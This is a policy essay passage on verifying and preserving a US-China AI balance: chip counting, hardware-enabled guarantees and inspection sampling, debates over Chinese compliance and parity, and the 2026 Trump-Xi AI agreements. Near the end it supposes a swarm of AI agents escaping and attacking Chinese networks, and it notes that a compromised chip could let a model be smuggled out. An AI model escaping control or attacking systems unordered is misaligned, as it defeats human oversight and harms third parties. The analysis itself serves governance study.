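Some of the balance is easy to observe. Large data centres need a lot of electricity and cooling, which satellites and utility records can reveal. If each AI chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a site that draws 150 megawatts can run at most 100,000 chips. On-site inspectors could count them, and factory records would show how many more existed elsewhere.

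They would learn much less about what the chips were doing, since the same chips can answer customers' questions or train a new model. Algorithms are even harder to monitor, because a researcher can memorize an important one. If two countries have 100,000 chips each, but one has a method that gets three times as much out of each chip, they are not equal, and even a perfect chip count would not reveal the difference. Outsiders might not hear of the method for months, just as they learned late of OpenAI's gains in pretraining.

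A balance is nevertheless easier to verify than a ban. If two countries have a million chips each and one hides another 50,000, its lead is only 5 percent, but those 50,000 chips may be enough to run a dangerous experiment that the two had agreed to ban. Governments that only want to know that neither is far ahead can therefore tolerate some cheating on hardware, though they have to worry much more about secret algorithms.

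Such uncertainty is Sarah Kreps's main worry about the period before AGI, which she calls the "pre-AGI zone" in her volume with colleagues. She sees AGI more as "cognitive infrastructure" than as a weapon, and thinks it could help governments predict events and avoid misunderstandings. That seems more likely if both the United States and China have it than if only one does.

Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, say that ambiguity can be an asset. The two views are easier to reconcile than they look because they concern different kinds of ambiguity. If China does not know exactly what would provoke an American attack, it can stay well away from anything that might. But it cannot tell which course is cautious if it does not know how advanced American AI is. It might attack a lab that was years from success, or wait while one succeeded.

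Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same volume, explain why ordinary inspections would be difficult. Arms control works fairly well for nuclear technology, which needs conspicuous facilities and has few uses. AI is in what they call a "dead zone" because its civilian and military versions are often functionally identical and both are spread throughout a country's economy and armed forces. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell them apart would learn military and commercial secrets, and few governments would allow that.

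Their solution is to make military AI recognisable instead of trying to control AI in general. A cartel of leading states and companies would set common standards to distinguish military systems from civilian ones, such as verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies might join because governments would pay more for compliant products, help with the cost of compliance, or shut non-members out of valuable markets.

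Watermarking military systems might work for drones and other weapons that carry their own software. It would do less to reassure two governments about the overall balance, which could depend on a model a company developed for ordinary customers. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, is skilled at hacking, but a military watermark would not have covered it because it came from a commercial lab.

### Chips with built-in guarantees

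Some researchers hope to use hardware to verify and enforce AI agreements. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small extra processor that would sit beside each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. It could prove certain facts about what the chip had computed, or block computations that would break agreed rules. The owner would not have to hand over the model or the data.

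Aarne and Petrie list guarantees about the balance of power as one possible use. Two governments might, for example, have their chips certify how much computing each devoted to training new models, or block any training run above an agreed size. Unlike a count of each side's machines, either measure would address the fear that the other side has quietly switched its data centres from serving customers to building a much stronger model.

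The two sides would first have to trust the hardware. China would have good reason to distrust a purely American design, given the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency weakened an encryption standard called Dual_EC_DRBG. Engineers from both countries could develop a new design together and justify every choice to each other. If they couldn't cooperate that closely, each side could supply its own security processor, and the chip would lock unless both processors gave the same output. A secret weakness in one processor would then be useless without a matching weakness in the other. The part that compared the outputs would still need a protective case that both sides trusted, and Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one country's case inside the other's.

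Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. They would assign finished chips to customers at random, so that a country could not sabotage a batch and then buy it. They would take apart a random sample, perhaps one chip in 1,000. If testing always exposes an altered chip, the chance of catching at least one of *n* altered chips is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Altered chips | Chance of catching at least one |
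|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Sampling is therefore good at catching the thousands of altered chips a country would need to train a frontier model in secret, but very poor at catching a single altered chip. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that one compromised device might be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the system, after which its new owner could run it anywhere.

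Millions of chips already in use lack the extra processor, which leaves another gap. If the world's stock of AI computing doubled every year and every new chip had the processor, the old chips would still provide an eighth of the total after three years. Inspectors would have to register and monitor them in the meantime. Aarne and Petrie think the industry could introduce a basic version fairly quickly, but that a high-assurance version would take longer. If AI automates its own research in 2027, as some forecasters expect, the high-assurance version will arrive too late.

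A device meant to preserve the balance could also upset it. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one bloc designed the processor for the other's chips, it might use a deliberate flaw to restrict them. One country could then switch off much of the other's AI, which would itself be a decisive advantage.

### Whether Beijing would cheat

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg argue that all of this is a trap. They say China favours agreements because it is behind and wants to slow the leader. In their view, American courts would make American companies obey an agreement, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about but did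 not punish, and Soviet violations of nuclear treaties.

Their technical objection resembles Vaynman and Volpe's. The same model can draft a legal brief, write a fraudulent email and help design a protein, without any change an inspector could see. They want Washington to deny China and its allies chips, chipmaking tools and remote access to computing, and otherwise to develop AI as fast as it can.

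Arms control verification has a mixed record. The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, but American satellites found it, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation and dismantled it. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme is a more worrying precedent. It continued for years after Moscow signed a treaty banning such weapons, in laboratories that could pass for civilian ones, and Western governments learned its scale mainly from defectors. AI chips, like the radar, are easier to detect than work on algorithms, which could be hidden as the weapons research was. This suggests that an agreement should limit hardware and should not depend on either side's word about its research.

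Dodge and Hochberg are less persuasive when they treat their own policy as the alternative to verification. They admit that some restricted technology gets past export controls. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted chips, and a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services. To prevent this, Washington would have to know where chips are and who is using them, which is much of what an inspector would need to know. They also cite estimates that American control over the supply of key technology has a half-life of five to ten years. If so, China will eventually be able to make its own chips, and the United States would then have less to offer in exchange for inspections than it has now.

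Their argument that compliance would be unequal is harder to answer. An American lab would struggle to hide a large illegal project from journalists, courts and its own staff, while a Chinese lab might manage it with the government's help. Any agreement worth having would therefore need to give the United States direct evidence from inside China and let it withdraw quickly if that evidence stopped coming.

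### Whether serious talks have to wait for parity

The opposite advice is that there is little point in negotiating controls while one side is ahead. China Books Review's *Before parity*, written shortly before a Trump-Xi summit in May 2026, argues from the Soviet precedent that no credible discussion of governing AI will be possible until Beijing has comparable capabilities. A government that is behind has reason to suspect that any limit would keep it there. The essay recommends that, until Beijing catches up, the United States neither rush to exploit its lead nor cooperate too early.

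Nuclear history only partly supports the idea that rivals must be roughly equal before they can reach arms agreements. The treaties that limited missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up. But Washington and Moscow set up their hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, when the United States was well ahead. Rivals can apparently agree to communicate and to stop some practices that harm both before they are equal, but it is harder for them to agree on limits to the weapons that decide who is stronger.

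The essay proposes a defensive catch-up period for the time before parity. When a new model crossed a clearly defined threshold above the state of the art, a pause would give others time to prepare their defences. The United States would observe this pause first, and China would promise to do the same if one of its models ever pulled ahead. Anthropic did something similar on its own when it gave Mythos to selected partners so they could find and patch flaws before anyone else exploited them.

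The essay proposes extending a little of that help to China. In exchange for Chinese restraint, Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos, up to a set limit, to test the software of an agreed list of important Chinese firms. China would get the repairs but not the model. It already benefits when American companies patch software that Chinese firms also use. This seems the most practical of the proposals for easing a sudden lead, because it limits the harm the leader could do to the follower without reducing the lead.

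A catch-up period suits hacking because programmers can fix a flaw in days or weeks, but no patch would help a country whose submarines had become visible, or protect its population from a new disease. The essay also doesn't specify the threshold or the length of the period. If the leader delayed its models by three months while capability was doubling every 3.6 months, it would give up a factor of about 1.8 in capability, which its companies would notice. If it delayed only their release and kept building better ones in private, the follower would have stronger defences against today's model but might still be unprepared for the next.

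### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The two governments have begun to talk without waiting for parity, but so far they have agreed on very little that would preserve it. Xi visited Washington in late September 2026. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two sides agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, hold a dialogue on AI in November, and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that they left technology competition and Taiwan unresolved.

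The two governments described the dialogue slightly differently. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence for exchanging views on risks and benefits. Before travelling to China in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would also share methods of testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

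After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military action by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than an understanding reached under President Biden, which covered only control of nuclear weapons, but it would be very difficult to verify. An officer who approves a machine's recommendations every few seconds is involved in the decision, and an inspector could not tell from the software how carefully he had read them.

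The incident channel may prove more useful. If a swarm of American AI agents escaped and began attacking Chinese networks, Washington could immediately tell Beijing that nobody had ordered it. Beijing might not believe the message, but without one it would be more likely to assume the attack was deliberate. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

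Neither summit produced a limit on computing, a right of inspection or a promise not to sabotage each other's laboratories. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said afterwards that American labs needed to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
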